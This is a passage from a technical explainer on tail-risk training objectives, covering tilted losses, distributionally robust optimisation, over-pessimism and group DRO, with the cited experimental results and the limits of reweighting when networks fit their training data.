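VaR selects model A, CVaR selects C and EVaR selects B. The last column shows that the best t depends on the losses, so there is no fixed conversion between α and t. Nevertheless, Li and colleagues show that minimising EVaR over a model's parameters is the same as minimising a tilted loss at some value of t.

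EVaR is coherent, unlike the tilted loss at a fixed t. Ahmadi-Javid proposed it partly because it can be used to efficiently solve a broad class of problems that are intractable with CVaR. The exponential helps when a loss is a sum of independent parts, because the tilted loss of the sum is then the sum of the parts' tilted losses, a property CVaR lacks.

### Experiments with positive tilts

Li and colleagues tested positive tilts on problems where average results can be good despite poor results on part of the data. In one test, 23 sensors jointly trained a vehicle classifier without pooling their data, with the tilt applied to each sensor's loss. Ordinary averaging gave 85.3% accuracy overall but only 42.1% on the worst tenth of the sensors. At t = 0.1, overall accuracy was the same and accuracy on the worst tenth rose to 70.7%, close to the 70.4% from an existing method designed for this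 purpose.

In another test, a model trained on 5,000 curve-fitting tasks learned starting parameters from which it could adapt to a new task after seeing a few examples. Averaging over tasks gave a mean error of 1.23 on new tasks and a largest error of 19.1. A tilt of t = 2 cut these to 1.14 and 13.6. Training on the worst task alone gave a mean of 1.25 and a largest error of 14.3, which is higher than with tilting even though this method targets the largest error directly. Li and colleagues attribute this result to the difficulty of solving a worst-case problem over so many tasks.

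The results on class imbalance are less clear-cut. On an HIV-1 data set with one rare-class example for every four common ones, ERM correctly classified 82.2% of rare-class test examples and 93.4% of all test examples. A tilt of t = 50 raised rare-class accuracy to 91.7% and lowered overall accuracy to 92.4%. Keeping the ERM model but changing the score at which it switches between classes gave similar results, with 91.6% on the rare class and 91.7% overall. Tilting's main advantage over this method was therefore 0.7 percentage points of overall accuracy.

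### Experiments with negative tilts

A negative tilt isn't a tail objective, because it gives the largest losses less weight than the average does. It is useful when those losses come from bad data. Li and colleagues used t = −2 in all their tests on noisy data. In a regression task on the activity of chemical compounds, they replaced some of the training targets with random numbers and measured the error on clean test data:

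| Share of random targets | ERM | Tilting, t = −2 | ERM without the corrupted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.87 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| 40% | 2.83 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| 80% | 4.74 | 1.68 | 1.04 |

The gains were smaller for neural networks. With 80% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 corrupted at random, tilting raised accuracy from 28.4% to 45.5%, far below the 79.2% that ERM reached on the clean examples alone. Tilting helped more when it was known which annotator had supplied each label. With 20 simulated annotators who always labelled correctly and 80 who guessed, tilting the annotators' losses gave 82.5% accuracy, as good as removing the guessers' labels.

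The noise in these tests had no pattern. When Li and colleagues used synthetic data in which 40% or 80% of the points were outliers with a consistent pattern of their own, tilting with t = −2 fitted the outliers and missed the clean data.

The hardest case is data with both rare classes and wrong labels, because both produce large losses but need opposite signs of t. Li and colleagues used two tilts, a negative one over the examples within each class and a positive one over the classes. They tested this on the HIV-1 data with one rare example for every twenty common ones and 30% of the labels reshuffled. Rare-class accuracy was 5.1% with one form of DRO, 24.0% with ERM, 25.2% with CVaR and 77.8% with the two tilts. The method relies on the classes being the right groups to protect. If we don't know which groups to protect, we can't tell from the size of a loss alone whether an example is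 rare or mislabelled, and Li and colleagues warn that a badly chosen t can magnify the effect of biased or corrupted data.

### Guarantees on unseen data

Most of the theory in those two papers concerns the training objective. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between the tilted loss on n training examples and the true mean loss when t is negative and losses are unbounded. If the mean of the squared loss is finite, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, provided that t also shrinks towards zero at that rate. So with plenty of clean data, the guarantee favours something close to ERM.

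A few outliers with enormous losses can shift an ordinary average by any amount, so no bound for ERM can depend only on the share of contaminated data. A negative tilt makes such a bound possible, because exp(tℓ) then always lies between 0 and 1. Making t more negative reduces the part of the bound due to contamination but increases other parts.

Aminian and colleagues used this trade-off in a formula for choosing t. In logistic regression with 1,000 training examples and normally distributed outliers added at a ratio of 35%, the expected loss on clean data was 0.30 with ERM, 0.20 with the t from the formula and 0.16 with the best t from a search. With outliers from a heavier-tailed distribution, ERM's loss was already 0.03 or less, so tilting could reduce it only slightly. Using the formula also requires knowing how contaminated the data are, which an engineer would usually have to guess.

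None of this covers positive t, the case that matters for tail objectives. When t is positive, exp(tℓ) has no upper limit, so a rare example missing from the training set could have dominated the sum.

### Numerical trouble at large tilts

Exponentials quickly exceed the largest number a computer can store. Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, give the example of t = 100, where exp(tℓ) overflows at a loss of 7.1 in double precision and 0.89 in single precision. At t = 138, the value needed above to approximate the maximum over a million examples, it overflows in single precision at a loss of about 0.64.

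The standard remedy is to subtract the largest loss from every loss before taking exponentials and add it back at the end. This keeps every exponent at or below zero and leaves the result mathematically unchanged. But it requires all the losses at once, and training usually works on small batches.

Small batches also weaken the tilt. In a batch of one example, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves the ordinary loss, so averaging over such batches gives ERM whatever the value of t. Larger batches only partly restore the tilt. For A at t = 1, the average tilted loss over all possible pairs of examples is 0.75, between the mean of 0.60 and the correct 1.195. Li and colleagues therefore keep a running estimate of the tilted loss on the whole data set and use it to scale the weights. Their solvers took at most two to three times as long as ERM. Their theoretical upper bound on the training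 time of the small-batch version grows exponentially with t, although they saw no such growth in practice.

Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, drop the logarithm for data that arrive one example at a time and minimise exp(tℓ)/t. Over a full data set, the best model is the same with or without the logarithm, because the logarithm preserves order. But the weights no longer add up to 1, so a loss of 3.0 multiplies an update by 20 at t = 1 and by 3.3 million at t = 5. In a toy regression with 10% outliers, they used a learning rate of 0.01 for t = −0.5 but only 0.0001 for t = 0.5.

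Gladin and colleagues instead replace the exponential with a function that grows in a straight line once the loss is large. Apart from a constant, their objective is

$$\min_\eta\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{rt}\log\left(1+r\,e^{t(\ell_i-\eta)}\right)\right\}$$

where r is a number between 0 and 1 (they call it ρ). No example can get more than 1/r times its ERM weight, and because the objective is an average over examples, small batches give unbiased gradients. It also connects the two tail objectives described so far. As r approaches zero it becomes the tilted loss, and if r stays at α while t grows, it becomes the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for CVaR.

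Gladin and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, a quarter of which had wrong labels. Training on the raw exponentials diverged at a learning rate of 0.001, so the rate had to be lowered to 0.0001, which made progress slow. With r = 0.1, training on the new objective worked at a rate of 0.01 and reached a lower value of the original objective. The engineer has to tune r as well as t, since a large r changes the objective noticeably and a very small one brings back the instability.

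## Distributionally robust optimisation: minimising loss under the worst nearby distribution

CVaR and tilting can both be written as contests with an adversary who reweights the training examples. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) takes the contest as its starting point. The engineer chooses a set of distributions that the model might meet, and training minimises the expected loss under whichever of them is worst for the model:

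$$\min_{w}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}_\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(w)],\qquad \mathcal{U}_\rho=\{Q: D(Q,P)\le\rho\}$$

Here P is the distribution of the training data, and D measures how far another distribution Q is from P. The set is called the uncertainty set (many papers call it the ambiguity set), and ρ is its size.

Rahimian and Mehrotra, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Scarf's work on the newsvendor problem, in which a seller chooses how many newspapers to buy before knowing the demand. Scarf looked for the order quantity that maximises expected profit under the worst demand distribution with a known mean and variance. Rahimian and Mehrotra place DRO between the older approaches of stochastic optimisation, which assumes that the distribution is known, and robust optimisation, which assumes only that certain outcomes are possible. If the uncertainty set contains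 P alone, DRO minimises the ordinary expected loss. If it contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, DRO minimises the largest possible loss.

### A limit on the adversary, not on the model

Training can proceed in rounds. A program computes the current model's loss on every example. The adversary then picks the permitted weights q that make the weighted average loss as high as possible, and the program updates the model along the weighted gradient,

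$$\sum_i q_i\nabla\ell_i$$

The update changes the losses, so the adversary picks new weights in the next round. Because the adversary always chooses after the model is fixed, the model's expected loss under any distribution in the set is guaranteed to be at most its worst-case loss.

The constraint in DRO, D(Q, P) ≤ ρ, limits which distributions the adversary can choose. It doesn't limit the model's loss, so if A, B and C all had losses ten times as large, DRO would still select one of them. Raising ρ doesn't set a stricter standard for the model either, because it only gives the adversary more distributions to choose from. In Rahimian and Mehrotra's general formulation, the engineer can separately add a hard constraint on the model, which requires some other quantity to stay within a limit under every distribution in the set.

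### Sets that reweight the examples

The choice of divergence D determines the tail objective. If no example's weight can exceed 1/α times its original weight (a bounded likelihood ratio), the worst-case loss is CVaR. If D is the KL divergence, a fixed limit on the divergence gives entropic value-at-risk, and a penalty proportional to it gives the tilted loss.

Another common choice is the χ² divergence, which for n examples is

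$$D(q)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(nq_i-1)^2$$

It is zero when the weights are equal. With ten examples, it reaches 4.5 when one example has all the weight.

The worst case over a χ² set has a simple form. Write m for the mean loss, σ for the standard deviation of the losses, and uᵢ = qᵢ − 1/n for the change in each weight. The changes add up to zero, so the adversary's average is

$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i=m+\sum_i u_i(\ell_i-m)$$

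The limit D(q) ≤ ρ means that the squares of the uᵢ add up to at most 2ρ/n, and the squares of the differences ℓᵢ − m add up to nσ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last sum is at most the square root of the product of these two numbers, which is √(2ρ) × σ. Hence

$$\max_{D(q)\le\rho}\ \sum_i q_i\ell_i\ \le\ m+\sqrt{2\rho}\,\sigma$$

The adversary reaches this bound by changing each weight in proportion to the example's distance from the mean:

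$$q_i=\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\sqrt{2\rho}\,\frac{\ell_i-m}{\sigma}\right)$$

At ρ = 0.5, √(2ρ) is 1, so the worst-case loss is the mean plus one standard deviation, which for A is 0.60 + 0.83 = 1.43. The loss of 3.0 gets a weight of 0.39, and the two losses of 0.1 get 0.04 each.

| ρ | A | B | C | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.705 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.78 | C |
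| 0.5 | 1.43 | 0.85 | 0.87 | B |
| 4.5 (the maximum) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | B |

A is best when ρ is below about 0.012, C when it is between 0.012 and 0.26, and B when it is above 0.26. CVaR and tilting select the models in the same order.

The formula is exact only if none of these weights is negative, which requires

$$\sqrt{2\rho}\,(m-\ell_{\min})\le\sigma$$

For A, this holds up to ρ = 1.38. Beyond that, the formula overstates the worst case, and at ρ = 4.5 it gives 3.09, which is more than the largest loss and so can't be an average of the losses.

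Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derive the formula this way and recommend minimising the worst case instead of the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. When the losses are convex in the parameters, the worst case is always convex too, but the standard deviation generally is not. Like tilting, DRO avoids negative weights. The choice of divergence matters less for small sets. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that most divergences are close to χ² when the weights are nearly equal, so using a small enough set often amounts to penalising variation in the losses.

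For any ρ, exact or not, Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a threshold formula like the one for CVaR:

$$\min_\eta\left\{\eta+\sqrt{1+2\rho}\ \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2}\right\}$$

The excess over η is squared here, so examples further above the threshold get more weight, whereas CVaR weights all examples above its threshold equally. At ρ = 2 the best threshold for A is 0.22, and the four examples with losses of 0.1 and 0.2 no longer get any weight. Duchi and Namkoong treat CVaR as a limiting case of the same family.

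### Wasserstein sets: moving the inputs

With all these sets, the adversary can only reweight examples already in the data, so an input that nobody collected keeps a weight of zero. Wasserstein sets remove this restriction by letting the adversary change the inputs.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least movement that turns one into the other. For an order p ≥ 1,

$$W_p(P,Q)=\left(\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\|x-x'\|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

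where π is a way of pairing inputs x from P with inputs x′ from Q. With p = 1 this is the average distance moved, so a budget of 0.1 lets the adversary move every input by 0.1, or one input in ten by 1. As p goes to infinity, only the largest movement counts, and every input can move by up to ρ.

That limiting case is adversarial training, in which a program looks for the small change to each input that raises the loss most, then trains the model on the changed inputs. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, search by taking a few gradient steps on the input, moving it back within the permitted distance whenever it goes outside. With a finite p, the examples share one allowance of movement, and the adversary can use most of it on the few inputs where movement raises the loss most.

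The ten losses of A, B and C are not enough to compute a Wasserstein score, since it depends on how each loss would change if the input moved. For a linear model the answer is simple. Suppose the prediction is b + β·x and the loss is the absolute error. Moving an input by a distance d changes the prediction by at most ‖β‖ × d (strictly, ‖β‖ is the dual of the norm that measures d). With p = 1, the worst case is therefore

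$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i-b-\beta\cdot x_i|+\rho\,\|\beta\|$$

and the adversary reaches it by moving every input by ρ in the direction that increases the error. So DRO here is ordinary training with a penalty on large coefficients, a technique that statisticians use anyway to prevent overfitting. For squared error, Hanselle and colleagues find that for small ρ the penalty is about 2ρ‖β‖ times the mean absolute error, so large coefficients cost more when the model fits badly.

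Wasserstein sets are harder to compute with than sets based on reweighting. In *DRO*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) released a software library with 14 versions of DRO, partly because they thought a lack of practical software was limiting its use. They report that exact solutions for popular Wasserstein versions are often slow even for linear models, and that only approximations exist for neural networks. Their improvements cut the running time of one Wasserstein version designed to resist outliers from 9,977 seconds to 141 on 10,000 examples, and that of the KL version from 32 seconds to about two.

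### What ρ means and how to choose it

The meaning of ρ depends on the set. In a χ² set it limits how unequal the weights can be, while in a Wasserstein set it is a distance between inputs, so its units depend on how the engineer measures that distance. Definitions of the χ² divergence also differ. Kuhn and colleagues leave out the factor ½, so their radius of 1 is the same as ρ = 0.5 here.

The right size also depends on what the engineer is worried about. If the model will meet the same distribution that produced the training data, the only problem is sampling error, which shrinks as the data set grows. The set should shrink with it, so let ρ = κ/n for some fixed κ. The variance formula becomes

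$$m+\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where σ/√n is the standard error of the mean. At κ = 1.35 this is the mean plus 1.645 standard errors, the usual upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. With ten examples, that means ρ = 0.135, which selects C. With 10,000 examples, it means ρ = 0.000135. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, prove that robust objectives of this kind give confidence intervals whose coverage becomes exact as the data set grows.

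Duchi and Namkoong's 2016 paper extends this to trained models. For bounded losses and a suitable κ, with probability at least 1 − C₁e^(−κ),

$$\text{true mean loss}\ \le\ \text{worst-case training loss}+\frac{C_2\,\kappa}{n}$$

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the problem. The average training loss can understate the true loss by an amount of order 1/√n, which is much larger than 1/n. They also prove that the trained model's true loss is, with high probability, at most

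$$\min_{w}\left\{R(w)+2\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{n}\mathrm{Var}(\ell(w))}\right\}+\frac{C\kappa}{n}$$

where R(w) is the true mean loss. If some model has both a low mean and a low variance, DRO therefore finds one nearly as good. They construct a case, which they admit is somewhat contrived, where DRO's excess loss shrinks like (log n)/n and ERM's only like 1/√n. In their classification experiments, the robust models did better on rare classes at a small cost on common ones.

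For linear models with d parameters, however, κ must grow roughly in proportion to d log n, and the theorem requires κ to be at most n. The theorem is therefore of little use for models with more parameters than training examples, which include many neural networks.

If the engineer expects the distribution itself to change, more data doesn't remove the problem, so ρ should stay fixed. At ρ = 0.5 the adversary adds a full standard deviation to the mean. With 10,000 examples that is 100 standard errors, far more than sampling error could explain. Duchi and Namkoong's 2018 paper analyses how much data this protection requires, for divergences that grow like the k-th power of the weights (k = 2 for χ²). Apart from logarithmic factors, the gap between the trained model's worst-case loss and the best possible one shrinks like 1/√n for k of 2 or more. For k = 1.5, which allows more extreme reweighting,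 it shrinks only like n^(−1/3), so halving the gap takes about eight times as much data instead of four. No other method can improve on these rates in general.

They call how to choose ρ for an expected shift an important open question. They mainly suggest splitting the training data into deliberately dissimilar validation sets, for example by label or by size of loss, and choosing the ρ that works well across them. This treats variation within the data as a stand-in for future change. Hanselle and colleagues tune the radius together with other settings and find that the preferred robustness method depends on the task, the performance measure and the validation data. Engineers have little basis for choosing ρ if their validation data contain nothing like the eventual shift.

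### The charge of over-pessimism

An uncertainty set usually contains many distributions that will never occur, and training against the worst of them can waste effort. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) argue in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that for classifiers, all of this effort may be wasted.

Their simplest result concerns the error rate, where the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The adversary can only move weight from right answers to wrong ones. With a χ² set at ρ = 0.5, a classifier with an error rate of 5% has a worst-case error rate of 27%, and one with 10% has 40%. The worst-case rate always rises with the ordinary rate until the worst case reaches 100%, so comparing classifiers by worst-case error gives the same ranking as comparing them by ordinary error.

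With the smoother losses normally used in training, such as cross-entropy, DRO does change the ranking, as the running example shows. But Hu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, DRO with common losses still selects the classifier with the lowest error rate on the training distribution. With limited data and a restricted model, they show for binary classification that any solution of the DRO problem also solves an ERM problem with a steeper loss that is more sensitive to outliers. They attribute these results to the difference between the training loss and the error rate, and to the adversary's freedom to reweight each example separately. They propose restricting the adversary to shifts with a plausible structure.

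I think DRO may still be useful for classification despite these theorems, because a restricted model often can't fit every part of the data, and a steeper loss then changes which part it fits poorly.

 Levy and colleagues, for example, trained linear image classifiers with DRO and found that they did better than ERM on unseen data.

A different complaint is that DRO sacrifices too much performance in favourable conditions. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, give the example of a newsvendor who buys papers at 0.1, sells them at 2 and faces demand of about 100. A missed sale costs far more than an unsold paper, so a large order makes sense. But a newsvendor using DRO orders fewer papers than one using ERM, because the worst distributions are those with low demand.

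Fiechtner and Blanchet propose minimising regret instead. The regret of a model w under a distribution Q is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any model could achieve under Q, and training minimises the largest regret over the set:

$$\min_w\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}_\rho}\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(w)]-\min_v\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(v)]\right\}$$

A distribution under which every model does badly then has little influence. With a Wasserstein set of radius 10, the results were:

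| Method | Papers ordered | Worst-case profit | Best-case profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 116.60 | 167.36 | 206.07 | 6.04 |
| DRO | 111.54 | 167.57 | 204.53 | 8.79 |
| Regret DRO | 125.48 | 166.55 | 206.39 | 3.07 |

DRO's profit was 0.21 higher than ERM's in the worst case and 1.54 lower in the best case. But minimising regret isn't a general replacement for DRO. When the loss is smooth, ERM has a single best model and the set of distributions is small, minimising regret gives almost the same model as ERM. For some quadratic losses it gives exactly the same model, whatever the set's radius. Where the two differ, computing the regret can be NP-hard even for simple piecewise-linear losses. Regret also treats a missed gain as equal to a loss of the same size, which suits a newsvendor better than someone trying to avoid bankruptcy.

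Pessimism is most severe when the quantity of interest is itself a tail measure. Consider the worst CVaR over a Wasserstein set of order 2 and radius ρ around a distribution of losses. Raising the worst fraction α of the losses by ρ/√α takes the distribution to the edge of the set and raises CVaR by the same amount. For standard normal losses and ρ = 0.1, CVaR at α = 0.01 rises from 2.7 to 3.7. At α = 0.000001 it rises from about 5 to about 105, and nearly all of the 105 comes from the choice of set.

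Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, analyses this inflation as α approaches zero. With Wasserstein sets, the inflation is greater when the original tail is lighter. With χ² sets, the worst case grows faster than the true tail risk if the original tail is heavy, and exceeds it by at least a constant factor if the tail is light. This happens because these sets include distributions with heavier tails than the original.

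Deo's alternative starts at a less extreme level, where there are enough data to estimate the tail, and extrapolates from there using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values. It then centres the uncertainty set on the extrapolated distribution and uses a divergence that penalises extreme reweighting strongly enough to exclude heavier tails. Under standard assumptions about the shape of the tail, the worst-case risk grows at the same rate as the true risk, or, for heavy tails, at the same rate on a logarithmic scale. In tests on Danish fire insurance losses and stock returns, the method avoided severely inflating the worst-case risk. It still depends on the tail following the same pattern beyond the data, which may not hold for a new kind of failure.

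### Protecting groups that nobody has named

An early use of DRO in machine learning dealt with minority groups whose members the engineer cannot identify. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) considers services such as speech recognition, where a low average loss can hide a high loss for people with a minority accent. If those people stop using the service, they supply less data, so the next model works less well for them and more of them leave.

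Hashimoto and colleagues chose χ² sets because they are easy to optimise and worked better than other divergences in their tests. They prove that the average loss of a minority group that makes up a share α of the data is at most the worst-case loss over a set of radius (1/α − 1)². The engineer needs to know only the smallest share a group might have, not who belongs to it.

The bound can be loose. For a group that makes up a fifth of the data, the radius is 16, or ρ = 8 with the factor ½. On ten examples, this lets the adversary put all the weight on one, so the bound for A is 3.0, whereas CVaR at α = 0.2 gives 1.95. A radius of 1/α − 1 is enough, because reweighting the data to match the group never multiplies an example's weight by more than 1/α. That gives ρ = 2 and lowers the bound for A to 2.26.

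In a simulation, two groups of users started out equally large and equally well served, and users left in proportion to the classifier's error rate. With repeated ERM training, one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs, while with DRO it stayed at about 80%.

They also built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a system to retype tweets in one of the dialects, rated it from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. Hashimoto and colleagues used the answers to simulate how the user population would change over time. For the African-American English tweets, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users retained from 0.70 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for the Standard American English tweets. The study did not observe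 users staying with or leaving a real service, and the workers stood in for a group by typing its tweets, whether or not they spoke the dialect.

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong later developed a method that controls the worst loss over all subpopulations of a given size (*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, 2020). They reported good results on unseen subpopulations in tasks including predicting wine quality and reoffending.

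Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans or admissions, because the high-loss group that DRO protects may not match any group that has suffered discrimination. They also leave open whether any algorithm can protect unknown groups and still resist outliers, which can have equally high losses.

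## Group DRO and networks that fit all their training data

The method of Hashimoto and colleagues protects minority groups without anyone having to name them, but it may protect a group that nobody had in mind. An engineer who can name the groups in advance can use group DRO, which restricts the adversary more tightly. The adversary can change how common each group is, but not the mix of examples within it.

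Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) tried group DRO on large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It made little difference on two of their three data sets until they stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. The reason also applies to CVaR and tilting.

### The largest group average

Number the groups from 1 to m, and write L_g(w) for the model's average loss on the examples in group g. Group DRO solves

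$$\min_w\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(w)\;=\;\min_w\ \max_{g}\ L_g(w)$$

where the weights q are non-negative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and the adversary reaches that term by putting all the weight on the worst group.

The result depends heavily on how the engineer defines the groups. In the running example, where the last two losses in each list came from a small hospital, group DRO selects C. If the small hospital had instead supplied the seventh and eighth examples, the worst group averages would be 0.64 for A, 0.76 for B and 0.72 for C. Group DRO would then select A despite its loss of 3.0, because that loss is averaged with seven smaller ones in the same group.

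Group DRO requires group labels for all training examples. The model doesn't take these labels as input, so they aren't needed after deployment.

### Training with moving group weights

Computing every group's average before each update would mean a pass through the whole data set. CVaR's threshold formula avoids such passes when it applies to single examples. Its group version takes the positive part of a group's average loss, which a few examples can't estimate without bias. Sagawa and colleagues therefore train the adversary alongside the model. Each step has four parts:

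1. Pick one of the m groups at random, all with the same probability, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where ℓ is the model's loss on the example and η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model's parameters in proportion to the group's weight:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,q_g\nabla\ell$$

Suppose both hospitals start with a weight of 0.5, η_q is 0.01 and the model's losses stay at A's values. After a hundred draws from each hospital, the small hospital's weight is about 0.84, and it keeps rising towards 1 for as long as the gap lasts. Under exponential tilting, by contrast, a fixed gap in loss gives a fixed ratio of weights.

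An earlier algorithm switched to the group with the highest average loss at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their algorithm shifts weight between groups gradually. If the losses are convex, the parameters averaged over T steps have a worst-group loss within order 1/√T of the best possible. An epoch takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training. Pethick and colleagues sample hard classes more often instead of giving them larger updates, and they show that both methods make the same update on average.

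The first part of the step draws a rare group as often as a common one, so even if the group weights never changed, the algorithm would train on balanced groups, unlike ERM.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues used three data sets in which a misleading feature usually goes with the right answer. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in pictures of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually go with contradictions, and only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs contain such a word and have one sentence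 that follows from the other.

Each combination of label and misleading feature forms a group, which makes four groups in the image data sets and six in MultiNLI. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group has the lowest. These are the percentages on test data:

| Training | Data set | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
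| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

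With standard training, ERM and group DRO both classified at least 99% of every group's training examples correctly. Group DRO matched ERM on CelebA and was barely better on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues summarise the results as no improvement, which is hard to reconcile with group DRO's 17-point gain on Waterbirds.

The strong penalty penalises large parameters, with a coefficient 10,000 times the usual one for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. Under it, neither method could fit all the training data. ERM fitted the rare group poorly, and its worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds training data fell to 35.7%, while group DRO's was 97.5%. Early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted all the data, had a similar effect. It was also the only method that helped on MultiNLI, where a stronger penalty did not.

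Regularisation on its own made ERM worse on the rare groups, so comparing the two methods at the same strong penalty exaggerates the benefit of group DRO. On Waterbirds, that comparison shows a gain of 63 points. When each method uses the best of these settings, group DRO reaches 86.0% and ERM reaches 60.0%, a gain of 26 points.

Even with the strong penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group did 15.4 points worse on test images than on training images, against 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an allowance for overfitting to each group's loss and minimised

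$$\max_g\left\{L_g(w)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

where n_g is the number of examples in the group and the engineer tunes C. At C = 2, which worked best on Waterbirds, the allowance is 0.27 for the group of 56 images and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA the gain was only 1.1 points.

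### When every training loss is zero

If a network brings every training loss to zero, then the mean, CVaR at any α, the tilted loss at any t, the worst case over any set of reweightings and the largest group average are all zero too. Losses can't be negative, so the network minimises all of these objectives, and none of them is a reason to prefer a different network. A hard constraint on the training losses wouldn't help either, because the network already meets any limit above zero.

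Cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero, but the argument still holds when it is close to zero. If the mean loss is ε, CVaR is at most ε/α and a group's average loss is at most εn/n_g. For the smallest Waterbirds group, n/n_g is about 86, so a mean training loss of 0.0001 limits the group's average loss to at most 0.0086.

Many different networks fit the training data this well, but they differ on new inputs. One might recognise birds by their shape. Another might rely on the background and memorise the 56 exceptions, which wouldn't help it classify a new waterbird on land. The training objective doesn't favour either network, so which one training produces depends on regularisation, when training stops, and the path it takes from its starting point.

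The argument doesn't cover every kind of DRO. With a Wasserstein set, the adversary can move the inputs, so a network that fits the original examples may still have a positive worst-case loss. Sagawa and colleagues also point out that generative models generally can't reach zero training loss, so tail objectives can still matter for them.

### Whether the path of training makes a difference

DRO trains a network differently from ERM, so in principle it could reach a better one of the networks that fit the data. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, under certain conditions, it reaches the same solution as ERM. Their result covers any procedure that repeatedly takes gradient steps on a weighted average of the training losses, even if the weights change at every step. This includes group DRO, CVaR and most other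 forms of DRO, as well as importance weighting, which gives each example a fixed weight.

A linear model with three parameters, trained with squared error on two inputs, shows why. The inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and both have a target of 1. If the parameters start at zero, every gradient step adds a multiple of each input to them, so they always have the form (a, b, b). Fitting both targets then requires a = 1 and b = ½. The weights on the two examples affect how quickly a and b reach these values, but not the values themselves.

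The same proof applies whenever the model has more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent. Zhai and colleagues checked it with a 784-parameter linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. For neural networks trained from the same starting point, they prove that the predictions of ERM and any such method become arbitrarily close as the width grows.

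A mild penalty on large parameters doesn't change this. If a wide network trained on squared error still reaches an average training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order √ε. In the six-image test, the three methods still agreed at a penalty coefficient of 0.1 but differed at 10, where the model could no longer fit the data. Similarly, the large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA came with models that didn't fully fit the training set.

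Classification needs a separate argument because cross-entropy keeps falling as the parameters grow, so they never settle. For a linear classifier on separable data, what settles is the direction of the parameters, and it approaches the boundary with the widest margin whatever the weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace this to the shape of the loss. When an example's margin m is large, its cross-entropy is close to e^(−m). Compare a weight of 100 on that loss with a weight of 100 on a loss that falls like 1/m:

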